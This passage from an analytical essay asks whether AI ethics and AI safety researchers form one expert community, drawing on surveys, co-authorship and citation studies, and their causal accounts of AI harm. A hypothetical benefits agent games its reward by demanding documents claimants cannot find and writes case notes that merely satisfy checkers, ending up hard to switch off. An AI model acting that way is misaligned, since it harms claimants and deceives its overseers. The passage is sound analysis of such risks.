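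These replies show that part of the premise holds. Even though no catastrophe has been observed, the biologist who designed a pathogen test is a better judge of it than a fairness researcher. But estimating the overall risk also requires predicting how companies, armies and regulators would behave, and knowledge of models gives nobody special authority on that.

Many fairness researchers are machine-learning scientists. Gebru trained in computer vision, and her audit of face classifiers with Buolamwini took contributory expertise in finding out how AI systems fail, which is a large part of assessing any risk. Their method of checking results separately for each group also transfers to safety. A model could refuse most dangerous requests on average but comply in one language, just as the face classifiers were accurate on average but made more errors on darker-skinned women.

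The reply does not apply to everyone at FAccT. A philosopher or lawyer there may have no training in machine learning and may also lack interactional expertise in it. Auditing a face classifier also doesn't teach anyone how an agent with access to a company's servers will behave. So the third premise is probably true of many people in the field, but its supporters would need a count to show that it is true of most.

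Strictly requiring experts to have knowledge of the most capable systems would also exclude many AI safety researchers. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers from universities and from the companies that build the most advanced models. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. University researchers were more sceptical than company researchers that this automation would lead to explosive growth. Company researchers may know more because they can work with models before release, or people who expect explosive growth may be more likely to join such companies. Twenty-five interviews cannot distinguish between these explanations, but a rule based on closeness to the technology would favour company staff over academics in both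 AI safety and AI ethics.

Even if all its premises are true, the argument supports a conclusion about most fairness researchers, not about any particular one. A rule about groups is a reasonable shortcut for an official who has an afternoon to assess hundreds of people, but a poor substitute for reading the work of ten candidates.

### The same test for safety researchers

If ethics and fairness researchers don't count as AI risk experts because they lack the relevant competence, the same argument applies to AI safety researchers who make claims about labour or discrimination. Judging whether a hiring filter is unlawful takes knowledge of employment law, and predicting how automation will affect wages takes knowledge of labour markets. Most safety researchers lack this knowledge, so they are not experts on those harms.

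Surveys of technical researchers suggest that technical expertise may not bring a settled understanding of how AI will affect work. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when every occupation would be fully automatable. Jobs consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close, but the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives 2042 and 2098 for the next round. Differences in the wording and order of the questions may account for some of the gap, but Grace and colleagues do not know what explains it.

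Grace and colleagues also told respondents to think about "feasibility, not adoption". Machine-learning researchers are well placed to judge what is feasible, but whether employers will buy the technology and what will happen to the people it replaces are questions for labour economists. A safety researcher might object that if machines could do everything better and more cheaply, the effect on jobs would hardly need an economist. That may be true, but governments also have to deal with the decades before that point, when machines do some tasks and people do others.

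AI ethics and fairness researchers are not automatically experts on employment. Someone who studies how delivery apps manage their drivers may know a lot about working conditions but have no method for forecasting unemployment. Safety researchers can qualify as fairness experts by doing fairness research. For example, one who shows that a chatbot refuses harmless requests more often in one dialect than in another has carried out a fairness audit.

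Economists and lawyers can use long records of data and court decisions to check many claims about jobs and discrimination. No such record exists for an unprecedented catastrophe, so an outsider's mistakes about jobs or discrimination are easier to expose than anyone's mistakes about catastrophe.

### How surveys choose their experts

Anyone who surveys AI experts must first decide who counts as one. AI Impacts, the research project Grace leads, surveyed researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed a similar population in 2019. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, published *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* in 2025. That year, Cian O'Donovan's team at University College London (UCL) published a larger survey of AI researchers. The Forecasting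 Research Institute regularly surveys a standing group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, surveyed safety and ethics researchers together.

| Survey | Whom the organisers invited | Could FAccT or AIES authors take part? | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Authors at five AI conferences and in one journal | Only with a paper at one of those six venues | 2,778 |
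| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Authors at the same six venues | Only with a paper at one of them | 1,580 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | Authors at two machine-learning conferences | Only with a paper at one of the two | 524 |
| Pew, 2024 | US-based authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences | Probably, since the list extended to ethics | 1,013 |
| UCL, published 2025 | Researchers whom the team selected | Unclear | About 4,250 |
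| LEAP, since 2025 | Specialists in computer science, the AI industry, economics and AI policy | Only as members of one of those groups | About 340 experts at launch |
| Bo and colleagues, 2026 | People who work on AI safety or ethics by their own account | Yes | 93 |

The AI Impacts surveys sampled authors from six venues: the leading machine-learning conferences NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the broader AI conferences AAAI and IJCAI, and the journal JMLR. Someone who published at AAAI's main conference was eligible, but someone whose only paper appeared at the AI ethics conference AIES was not. This rule is transparent, hard to manipulate and suited to a survey about technical progress. But AI Impacts also asked the same sample to estimate the chance of human extinction.

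For the 2024 round of its survey, published in September 2026, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, according to Portfolio. After it removed people it had invited by mistake, 1,580 remained. The median respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 10%, up from 5% a year earlier. Portfolio attributed the fears to "AI researchers" in its headline, but warned in the article that the sample did not represent all AI experts. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes the respondents more precisely as researchers who had published at top AI venues.

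Opening the survey to FAccT and AIES would probably not have moved that median much. The two conferences publish few papers, as Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's count showed, while AI Impacts wrote to nearly 20,000 people who had published in a single year. The median could still hide fairness researchers' views if they were eligible, so readers would need results by subfield to learn whether they disagree with the rest. Grace and colleagues asked respondents which area of AI they had worked in longest, but their main text does not report estimates of extinction risk by area.

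Other features of the sample may matter more. Portfolio reports that staff at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the six venues. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, notes that expert surveys may over-represent researchers optimistic about the field's potential. Women replied to the 2023 survey at about two-thirds of the usual rate and generally expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they made up only about a tenth of those invited. A few people told AI Impacts why they declined the 2024 survey, and one reason was that long-term risks draw attention away from "systemic problems". The twelve replies are too few to show how common this objection was, but the results leave out anyone who declined because of it.

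AI Impacts has a good reply to the suspicion that worried safety researchers inflated the result. Only 10.3% of the 2023 respondents said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and the median estimate of extinction risk was still 5% among those who had given the subject little or no thought. This makes the figure more credible as a report of what machine-learning researchers think. It also means that most of the people behind the best-known "expert" estimate of extinction risk would not count as experts under the narrow definition.

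The AI Impacts surveys also contain evidence on how technical researchers regard fairness. Grace and colleagues asked whether society should give AI safety research more priority, and included bias in AI among the examples of such research for half of the respondents. Including it did not affect the answers, and 70% of all respondents wanted more priority. Respondents also rated how much concern eleven possible harms deserved. Bias that worsens injustice ranked sixth, just above a powerful system whose badly set goals cause a catastrophe. These researchers placed the two harms close together even though none were sampled as fairness specialists. The question did not separate how likely a harm was from how bad it would be, so the ranking is weak evidence of how respondents judged either.

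Zhang and colleagues' survey is dated, since they ran it three years before the release of ChatGPT, but it bears directly on Haas's idea. They cite Haas and expect AI researchers to help govern AI as epistemic communities helped govern earlier technologies. They wrote to 3,030 authors from NeurIPS and ICML, and 524 completed at least part of the survey. They did not recruit from FAccT or AIES.

Respondents nonetheless put bias in criminal justice among the five most important issues for companies and governments to manage, along with the safety of self-driving cars, failures of critical systems, data privacy and mass surveillance. They rated bias in hiring slightly lower. Men tended to score every issue lower than other respondents, so a sample with more women could have produced higher scores throughout. Zhang and colleagues compared respondents by gender, workplace and place of undergraduate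 study, but did not compare them by research subfield in their main findings.

Pew drew on a longer list of conferences, covering business, policy, social science and ethics as well as technical research, but included only experts based in the United States. Of these experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of American adults. People who present work at AI conferences have usually chosen a career in AI, which could explain some of the gap, and a different mix of conferences could change its size. In its main report, Pew compared experts by sex and type of employer but did not present fairness and safety researchers as separate groups.

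The UCL survey is the largest of these, but its invitation list is harder to assess. Grace's *FAQ* criticises its response rate of 4%, against 15% for the 2023 AI Impacts survey, and its lack of a transparent rule for selecting the population. Grace runs a competing survey, so she has an interest in the comparison. Still, if the selection rule is unclear, it is also unclear how far the sample includes FAccT and AIES authors. O'Donovan's team found researchers more positive about AI than the public, and the size of that difference would depend on how many of the researchers study AI's harms and how many build AI products.

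LEAP's four professional groups include economists and policy specialists whom a survey of machine-learning authors would miss, because LEAP does not rely mainly on conference lists. A fairness researcher could belong to the computer science or policy group, but the panel has no category for people who study discrimination or accountability. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary reports the experts as a single group, with an estimate of 62% for a major harmful event, so readers cannot see from it whether the economists and the computer scientists agreed. The event is defined as fifty deaths or $100 billion in damage, which would cover a deadly train crash but might never cover a welfare system that wrongly cut off thousands of people.

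On some LEAP questions, the panel both makes the forecast and later decides whether it came true. The Forecasting Research Institute could not easily define "rapid" AI progress by 2030, so it asked panellists to predict what share of the panel would judge that such progress had happened. The average expert predicted 23%. After readers complained that this looked like an ordinary probability, the institute reworded its report, according to the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*. If the panel had included more fairness researchers, the forecasters would have had to predict the judgments of a different group.

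Only Bo and colleagues built their survey around the range of people whose expert status is disputed. They recruited mainly from the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which attracts more technical safety researchers than FAccT or AIES does, and they included governance practitioners and independent researchers who may not publish. They reported results for four groups: 32 technical researchers, 26 sociotechnical, 25 in governance and 10 normative (people who work on values and principles). Technical researchers tended to place less value on studies with human participants than the others did. Someone surveying only NeurIPS authors could have mistaken that preference for the view of the whole field. Their sample has limits too, since 91% of respondents lived in North America or Europe, and people who attend a conference on both safety and ethics are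 probably more sympathetic to the other field than those who stay away.

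## Whether the two groups form one research network

Haas's definition requires a network, whose members have some contact with one another, whereas surveys treat experts as separate individuals. He does not say how much contact is enough. Researchers' contact is easiest to observe in print, where they coauthor papers, cite one another and respond to one another's arguments.

Two studies found that AI ethics and fairness researchers and AI safety researchers mostly work apart. Roytburg and Miller (2025) mapped who wrote papers with whom in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) looked for citation and response between the two groups, and classed 95.4% of papers as disengaged. The separation is real, but the headline figures exaggerate it because they partly reflect how the studies sorted papers and people.

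### Sorting the papers and their authors

Roytburg and Miller, computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon and Emory universities, built their map in six steps:

1. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve venues for the years 2020 to 2025. Four venues were the general conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI, and five covered natural language processing (software that handles human language). The other three were FAccT, AIES and SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning.
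2. They searched for 114 keywords that they associated with safety, such as "reward hacking" and "red teaming", and 102 that they associated with ethics, such as "disparate impact" and "worker surveillance". This left 11,831 papers.
3. A language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, read each title and abstract and judged whether the paper's main topic was AI safety or AI ethics. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.
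4. They divided the number of safety keywords in each paper by the number of keywords from both lists. A paper with a score of 1 was "pure" safety, a paper with a score of 0 was "pure" ethics, and anything in between was "mixed".
5. They combined the scores of each author's papers and labelled the author in the same way.
6. They dropped everyone with only one paper in the collection, then linked any two of the remaining 4,564 authors who had written a paper together.

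The third step was necessary because the keywords were unreliable. In a test on 225 papers, the safety keywords found 90.67% of the safety papers and the ethics keywords found 80% of the ethics papers, but they also picked out 41.3% and 56%, respectively, of the papers that did not belong. The success rates may be inflated, since the safety and ethics papers in the test came from the same surveys that had supplied the keywords.

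The language model did better. In a sample of 120 decisions, one human checker agreed with it 109 times and the other 113 times. The two checkers agreed with each other 111 times. Roytburg and Miller report this as a Cohen's kappa of 0.925, but that figure is the raw agreement rate, 111 divided by 120. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement, so the true kappa must be lower.

In the fourth step, Roytburg and Miller went back to the keywords, basing their labels on keyword counts instead of the field that the language model had named for each paper it kept. Their lists include some very general words, such as "testing", "validation" and "explainability" for safety and "transparency" and "copyright" for ethics. A study of how to explain loan refusals to applicants could therefore be labeled a pure safety paper, and a fairness audit that mentioned validation could be labeled a mixed one.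 The labels describe an author's vocabulary, which is only a rough guide to the author's research community.

Searching by keyword does have an advantage, since it finds ethics papers that a search of the field's two main conferences, FAccT and AIES, would miss. Those conferences supplied 1,349 of the final papers, but 2,959 papers counted as pure ethics, so more than half of the ethics papers must have come from other venues.

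### How far apart the groups are

Homophily is the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves. Roytburg and Miller measure it as the share of co-author links that join two people from the same group. That share was 83.1% for all links, 73.5% for links involving a safety researcher and 68.2% for links involving an ethics researcher.

They also counted steps between authors. A co-author is one step away, a co-author's co-author is two, and so on. The table gives the share of author pairs that are within a given number of steps of each other.

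| Longest chain | Two safety researchers | Two ethics researchers | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 steps | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 steps | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

To estimate the effect of chance, Roytburg and Miller kept the network the same and shuffled the safety and ethics labels among the authors. In the shuffled version, five steps connected 21.5% of cross-group pairs, compared with 16.9% in the real one. The two groups are therefore somewhat further apart than two arbitrary groups in the same network would be. By seven steps, the difference between cross-group pairs and the average for pairs within a group was no longer statistically significant.

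The table also shows that a chain of up to five or seven steps is more likely to connect an ethics researcher with a safety researcher than with another ethics researcher. Short chains are most common among safety researchers, which gives some support to the verdict that only AI safety researchers form an epistemic community. But the keyword list runs from facial recognition to copyright, so it gathers people with little reason to work together. Even among safety researchers, 60% of pairs had no chain of seven steps or fewer.

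### What the 83.1% means

The overall figure for homophily is higher than the figure for either group because a link between the groups counts once in the total but also counts against each group separately. Roytburg and Miller do not explain this, but it follows from their percentages, which imply that out of every 1,000 links, about 469 join two safety researchers, 362 join two ethics researchers and 169 join one of each. Links within a group therefore make up 831 of the 1,000. Safety researchers take part in 638 links, the 469 among themselves and the 169 with the other group, and 469 is 73.5% of 638. For ethics researchers, 362 of 531 links is 68.2%. The same calculation reproduces the study's other homophily figures to within a tenth of a percentage point.

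The calculation has no category for mixed authors, although they made up 51.0% of the network, compared with 27.0% for pure safety authors and 22.0% for pure ethics authors. If mixed authors had been left out, homophily would be 100% by definition. A pure safety author and a pure ethics author can never have written a paper together, because that paper would have to score 1 for the first author to be pure and 0 for the second. Roytburg and Miller must therefore have assigned each mixed author to one side, presumably the one that supplied most of that author's keywords. The study's description of the 83.1% as collaboration between authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics" doesn't fit its numbers, because many of those authors had published on both.

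If authors had drawn their papers at random from the collection, about 59% of those with exactly two papers would have been in the mixed group, and the share would have been higher among those with more. The actual figure was 51%, so authors do specialise, but much less than Roytburg and Miller's word "schism" suggests. General keywords may have put some specialists in the mixed group.

The 83.1% has a similar problem. If people chose co-authors at random, two groups of similar size would have about half of their links inside a group, so links between the groups are about a third as common as chance would make them. That is still a considerable separation, but part of it is automatic. Two co-authors share at least one paper, and that paper helps decide both of their labels. For an author with only two papers, the shared paper is half of the record. Shuffling the labels removes both this automatic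 resemblance and any real preference for co-authors in the same group, so it can't show how much of the gap each one explains. A fairer test would label each author in a pair using only the papers the two had not written together.

Roytburg and Miller also linked papers that shared an author, and 71.2% of these links stayed within a group. More than half of the links involving a safety paper led to an ethics paper, which means that someone had written both. Random linking would have produced even more links between the groups, but this share is still hard to reconcile with two communities whose members never meet.

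### Does the connection depend on a few people?

Roytburg and Miller argue that the connection between the groups is fragile because it runs through a few well-connected authors. The 1% of authors with the most co-authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest co-authorship chains between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher, and the top 5% lay on 88.1%.

Their shuffled networks weaken this argument. When authors were labeled safety or ethics at random, the top 1% still carried 52.9% of the chains between groups, and the top 5% carried 86.4%. A few people hold most co-authorship networks together, however the authors are grouped, and the actual division between safety and ethics adds only about five percentage points to the top 1%'s share. In a second comparison, Roytburg and Miller kept each author's number of links but changed whom the links led to, and the top 1% then carried 38.3%. The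 combined network therefore depends more on a few people than the number of links per author would explain, but this has little to do with the division between safety and ethics.

The study also reports that removing the 100 best-connected authors cut the share of chains running through the top 1% to 0.0%. The two communities were still connected, because the top 5% carried 81.8% of the chains between them. The blogger bradleclerc, in *Closing the Gap*, misread the 0.0% as showing that they were completely disconnected. The top 1% share also fell to zero in both randomised networks.

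Homophily rose from 83.1% to 90.7% after Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected authors, which is a better sign that the connection between the two groups depends on a few people. Those authors make up less than a tenth of the network but evidently account for many of the links between the groups. A government that wanted advisers who understood both literatures could start with them.

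### Comparisons with other research

Judging whether 83.1% is high for neighbouring research fields requires knowing what is normal elsewhere. bradleclerc compares it with a 2020 analysis of Brazilian science by Lopes and colleagues, in which 35.2% of collaborations crossed a disciplinary boundary. Only about 17% of links crossed between AI safety and AI ethics.

The blogger admits that the two numbers do not correspond directly, and the different numbers of categories make the comparison even harder. If a country had ten equally large disciplines, random collaboration would keep only 10% of links inside a discipline, so a real figure of about 65% would show a very strong preference for collaborating within one's own discipline. With two groups, random collaboration would keep about half of the links inside. Relative to chance, Brazilian disciplines could easily be more closed than the two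 AI groups. A more useful baseline would be the result of applying the same keyword method to two neighbouring parts of AI that nobody describes as hostile to each other, such as computer vision and natural language processing.

For comparison, a group of doctoral students in social science drafted a map of co-authorship within AI safety alone. They used 200 papers from 2015 to 2025, picked by hand to represent what people in the field regard as essential reading. The papers had 1,815 authors from 363 institutions, and more than 95% of these authors belonged to one connected network. Universities held the most central positions in it, although Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the most papers. Researchers at these companies tended to work with colleagues at the same company. Fewer than a tenth of the authors had more than one affiliation, but this group made up over 60% of the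 top quarter of authors ranked by how often they lay on the shortest chains of co-authors linking other people.

The students concluded that AI safety looks more like a place where independent institutions trade knowledge, money and computing power than like a unified field. On that description, safety researchers also form clusters, connected by a small number of people who have moved between institutions. Relying on go-betweens would then be normal within AI safety, not peculiar to its border with ethics.

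Early readers of the map told the students that 200 papers was too few and that the collection might leave out much of the work from non-profit fellowship programmes. The papers also averaged at least nine authors each, which makes it easy for nearly everyone to be connected. Because the students chose papers that insiders already admire, the map shows how researchers with influential papers are connected but shows little about people on the edges of the field.

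### Do they respond to one another?

People can influence each other without writing papers together. Roytburg and Miller chose co-authorship over citations because people may cite a paper to agree with it, to criticize it or merely to be polite. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh addressed this problem by having a language model assess how each of 3,555 papers treated the other field. Their figures here come from the October 2026 version of the study, which differs from the March version.

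The model gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4. The first, engagement, measures how directly a paper discusses the positions, priorities or arguments of the other field. A paper that only cites the other field in passing scores 2. The second, integration, measures how far a paper brings the concerns and methods of both fields into one framework. Studying a topic from the other field does not count as engagement, so an ethics paper about aligning a model with human values scores 1 unless it also discusses AI safety as a field. The two scores place every paper in one of four modes:

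| Mode | Definition | Engagement | Integration | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Refusing to deal with the other side or withdrawing from it | Low | Low | 3,392 |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Pursuing separate agendas and acknowledging the other side only in words | Low | High | 72 |
| Critical bridging | Setting out disagreements openly while looking for common ground and joint work | High | High | 59 |
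| Radical confrontation | Trying mainly to discredit the other side | High | Low | 32 |

The definitions and the scores do not always match. A paper can count as disengaged without refusing anything. The definition of coexistence describes people who talk past each other, but a paper needs a high integration score to qualify, which means it must at least argue that the concerns of the two fields are connected. Some of the 72 coexistence papers may therefore have done more to join the fields than the label implies. Adding them to the bridging papers gives 131 papers, or 3.7% of the total, that combined the concerns of both fields in some substantial way.

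Confrontation was more common on the ethics side. Of the 32 confrontational papers, 26 were ethics papers and six were safety papers, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh give as 1.48% and 0.34% of the two collections. Safety papers were more likely to build bridges, with 38 doing so compared with 21 ethics papers. These differences may partly reflect where each group publishes, so they don't show that ethics researchers started the quarrel or that safety researchers are more open-minded. FAccT and AIES publish philosophers and social scientists, for whom criticising another school of thought is normal, while a technical paper from a company laboratory has little room for it. The study also leaves out blog posts, where safety researchers do much of their arguing, and both groups' public quarrels in newspapers and on social media.

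The few papers that engaged with the other field were less hostile than a label like "confrontation" suggests. A language model recorded 1,254 instances in which these 163 papers took a position on a risk or a remedy. The papers endorsed the idea in 70.89% of instances, attached conditions in 26.32%, and rejected it in only 1.36%. About 44% of both confrontational and bridging papers also discussed how to describe catastrophic risk. This pattern resembles the debate that Haas allows inside an epistemic community. However, no independent reader checked this part of the coding, and 163 papers are a small and unusual sample of either field.

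### How reliable are the four modes?

Human readers checked the model's two scores on 272 papers. Before they saw its reasoning, their agreement with the model, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. After they read the reasoning and reconsidered, kappa rose to 0.68 and 0.62. The model may have pointed out passages they had overlooked, or it may have persuaded them. The first pair of figures shows mediocre agreement, and it is the better guide to how well two separate readers would agree because the second pair is not independent of the model.

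Disengaged papers would still be the majority unless the model had misclassified more than 1,600 of them, but errors of that kind could greatly change the smaller counts. Misclassifying just 1% of the disengaged papers would affect 34 papers, more than the whole confrontational group. Even fewer errors could change the ratio of ethics to safety papers in that group, because only six of them were safety papers.

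Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also selected the two collections differently, choosing ethics papers by venue and safety papers largely by employer and subject. For ethics, they took all papers in the FAccT and AIES proceedings since 2018, whatever their subject. Safety has no comparable conferences, so they combined the 383 papers from their earlier review with 1,397 others, found mainly by going through the publications of 35 organisations, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Redwood Research and the UK AI Security Institute. They kept only papers that focused on AI safety.

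A safety researcher who publishes at FAccT counts as an ethics author, and a fairness researcher who publishes at NeurIPS may not appear at all. Roytburg and Miller's count suggests that this omission is large. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also left out work on "sociotechnical AI safety", the approach that Lazar and Nelson recommended, because they found it unclear what the term covers in practice. Their reason is understandable, but people who use that label are among the most likely to engage with both fields, so leaving them out probably makes the literatures look further apart than they are.

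The AI safety and ethics literatures have come to use more similar language over time. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the wording of titles and abstracts year by year and found that the wording of safety papers shifted towards that of ethics papers more than the reverse. They warn that AI writing tools may be making all scientific prose sound alike. The two literatures also share several research topics, so their wording could be similar even if the researchers have no contact with each other.

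### Publication records and membership

The 2,328 mixed authors in the co-authorship study show that "ethics researcher" and "safety researcher" often describe the same person at different times, even if the keywords mislabelled some of them. An official who sorted candidates into two lists would have to put many people on both. Officials can also use publication records to find people who have published on both subjects, which is more useful for choosing advisers than a percentage.

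But the records cover an unrepresentative set of people. Roytburg and Miller began with 20,690 authors and dropped the 16,126 who had only one paper in the collection, because including them would have made the network too sparse to analyse. A labour lawyer with one paper at FAccT and a dozen in law journals would be dropped, while a computer scientist with two short conference papers would be kept. Researchers in law, sociology and economics often publish in journals and books, so the study probably makes AI ethics look more like computer science than it is. It also misses contact that doesn't lead to a joint paper. For example, Roytburg and Miller presented their study at the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which brings together people from both groups, although they complained that its call for papers put safety and ethics in separate tracks.

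Haas started from delegation lists and diplomatic briefings, so co-authorship was not his test of a network either. Scientists who advise different governments may share an account of a problem and a policy aim without ever writing a paper together, while co-authors who agree on every experiment in their paper may disagree about whether there should be a treaty.

Funding could also separate researchers who would otherwise agree. The blogger bradleclerc estimates that one funder, Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), supplied about 60% of outside funding for AI safety in 2024, while universities, public agencies and progressive foundations mostly paid for ethics research. A researcher who wanted to study how a model internally represents race might fit neither set of grant criteria. bradleclerc does not test this explanation, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list the influence of funding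 as an open question. If it is correct, donors' preferences partly explain the gap between the two networks, and the researchers may disagree less than their publication records suggest.

Even a complete separation between the two groups would not show who is an expert. Epidemiologists and structural engineers seldom write papers together, but a government preparing for an earthquake needs both. Publication patterns are modest evidence against the two AI groups already forming one epistemic community. They do not show whether the groups are rivals with opposing views of how AI does harm or specialists who have divided the work, because rivals and specialists alike would publish separately.

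## What each group believes causes harm from AI

Haas's second condition is shared causal beliefs, which here means explaining harm from AI in the same way. Two groups can do this even if they seldom write papers together. AI safety researchers and AI ethics and fairness researchers each have a typical explanation with four causal steps.

### Two causal chains

The safety account starts with the system:

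1. Capability: developers build a system that can plan, write code and use other software without a person approving each step.
2. Wrong objective: training rewards something close to what the designers wanted, but not quite the same.
3. Loss of control: the system pursues that objective in ways nobody intended, and people notice too late or cannot stop it.
4. Harm: the damage grows with the system's abilities and could be catastrophic.

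The ethics account starts with the people who commission and sell the system:

1. Institutions: a company or public body decides to automate something, and its managers decide whose problems count.
2. Data and incentives: records of past decisions carry past discrimination into the system, and developers gain more from selling it quickly than from checking it.
3. Unaccountable deployment: nobody has to explain the system's decisions, and few people can get them overturned.
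4. Unequal harm: the mistakes fall mostly on people with little power to object.

According to TIME's summary, Margaret Mitchell and Timnit Gebru, who led Google's AI ethics team, argued in 2020 that large language models entrenched social inequalities partly because corporations put size ahead of safety.

Ethics and safety researchers' accounts of how AI causes harm differ most over the designers' intentions. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list the mechanism behind each type of risk in the two literatures. In the ethics literature, discrimination can come from a system "accurately reflecting natural speech", including the injustice in it. In the safety literature, the category closest to loss of control covers systems that pursue goals their designers did not intend. A system that does exactly what its designers wanted can therefore cause harm through the ethics mechanism but not through the safety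 one.

Neither chain describes everyone. Many safety researchers also blame institutions, especially competition between AI companies. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found this theme in about one in seven of the papers that engaged with the other field or combined its concerns with their own. Those papers largely agreed that competition undermines safety precautions.

### One benefits agent, explained twice

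Suppose a government agency uses an AI agent (a model that acts through other software) to reduce wrongful benefit payments. The agent has access to claimants' records and can ask for documents, approve claims and stop payments.

A safety researcher would probably look first at the agent's objective. The agency cannot observe wrongful payments directly, so it might reward the agent for each stopped payment that nobody restores within three months. The agent could then score well by asking for documents that claimants will struggle to find, since many of them will give up. If managers check a sample of files, training could also favour case notes that satisfy the checkers whether or not the decision was right. By the time anyone notices, the agency may have dismissed the staff who could decide claims by hand, leaving it unable to switch the agent off without stopping everyone's payments.

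An ethics researcher would start earlier, when a ministry under pressure to save money chose to count wrongful payments but not wrongful refusals. The agent learned from past fraud investigations, which concentrated on a few poor neighbourhoods, so it flags more people there. The supplier keeps the agent's workings secret, and the letter to the claimant gives no reason. An appeal takes months, and claimants without savings may lose their homes while they wait.

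Both researchers are explaining the same missing payment, and both would object to the measure used to train the agent, but they disagree about what would have prevented the harm. The ethics researcher would expect harm even if the agent had followed the ministry's wishes exactly, because those wishes were part of the problem. The safety researcher would still worry about a completely fair ministry, because it would have to train the agent on a rough measure of what it wants.

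In ethics researchers' account, harm does not require an advanced system. In the late 2010s, Australia's Robodebt scheme averaged people's yearly income across fortnights and demanded money back from those whose benefits did not match. The calculation worked as officials had designed it, but people with irregular work received demands for money they did not owe. A safety researcher could answer that a fixed formula at least cannot change its behavior in response to the people who check it.

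### Shared and separate risk topics

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also sorted their corpus of FAccT, AIES and AI safety papers by topic. They drew up 60 specific kinds of risk for ethics papers and 56 for safety papers. One of them then gave each paper up to three labels on the strength of its title and abstract, first from its own field's list and then from both lists combined. A paper that received a label from the other field's list pointed to a shared topic. They highlight seven:

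| Shared topic | Typical concern in ethics papers | Typical concern in safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque models | Explanations that are missing, unsuitable or no use to the person affected | Understanding, monitoring and controlling a model's inner workings |
| Wrong specifications | Misunderstandings between people and systems, and bias that emerges in use | Wrong assumptions about what a system should do or can do |
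| Weak benchmarks | Fair and equitable outcomes | Poor performance, misuse and uncontrollable capabilities |
| Lack of governance | Liability and accountability | Technical reliability throughout a system's life |
| Undisclosed data | Ownership of training data, and illegal or abusive content in it | Effects of data on what a model can do and what it memorises |
| Changing data | Loss of fairness | Loss of performance |
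| Malicious use | Unethical commands and, more recently, attacks on models | Attacks on models and poisoned training data |

Some topics appeared almost entirely in one field's papers. Ethics papers covered automated management of workers, data collection without consent, unequal environmental effects and the lack of recourse against automated decisions. Safety papers covered dangerous exploration by agents, systems that improve themselves, collusion between agents, and models whose written reasoning does not match how they reached an answer.

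The topics both groups study tend to fall in the middle of the two chains, where people misunderstand a system or test it badly. Most of the topics specific to one group are nearer the ends. For the benefits agent, a claimant's lack of recourse gets much attention only in the ethics literature, and collusion between agents gets much attention only in the safety literature.

The two fields meet most directly over human values. Among the papers that engaged closely with the other field, about a third discussed moral reasoning, compared with a tenth of the disengaged papers. The proportions for reward modelling (training a system on a learned measure of what people want) were similar. Some papers tried to answer an ethical question with a method of this kind. The confrontational papers expressed doubt that anyone could combine people's conflicting values into a single target. Their objection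 in effect raises the question of whose standard determines that an objective is wrong, which the chain of causes described by safety researchers does not settle.

These results are rough. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not check the topic labels against an independent reader's, and an abstract may leave out a paper's minor concerns. They also stopped collecting papers in July 2025.

### Can the two accounts be joined?

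*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, FAccT 2022) argues that debates about AI ethics and policy usually assume the systems work, although many systems on sale do not. Some attempt the impossible, such as detecting criminality from a face. Others contain engineering mistakes, fail in conditions their makers did not foresee, or never had the abilities the seller advertised. On this account, people are harmed because institutions trust systems that don't work. According to Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, this means that safety researchers' fear of losing control of AI assumes a functionality that deployed systems often lack.

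The argument is strong for the kind of software that a benefits agency might buy. It does not refute safety researchers' account of how AI could cause harm, because a model may be poor at judging benefit claims but good at finding weaknesses in a computer network. The argument also dates from 2022, and the best models have become much more capable since then. Many safety researchers study how noisy data and unusual inputs make systems fail, so not all of them assume that systems work well.

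People often describe the disagreement as one between near-term and long-term harm. Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone objected to those labels in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), a paper at AIES, because they mix four separate distinctions:

- Capabilities: does the research concern present systems or much more advanced ones?
- Impacts: will the effects come soon, or do they stretch far into the future?
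- Certainty: does the research deal with well-understood problems or speculative ones?
- Extremity: how large is the harm?

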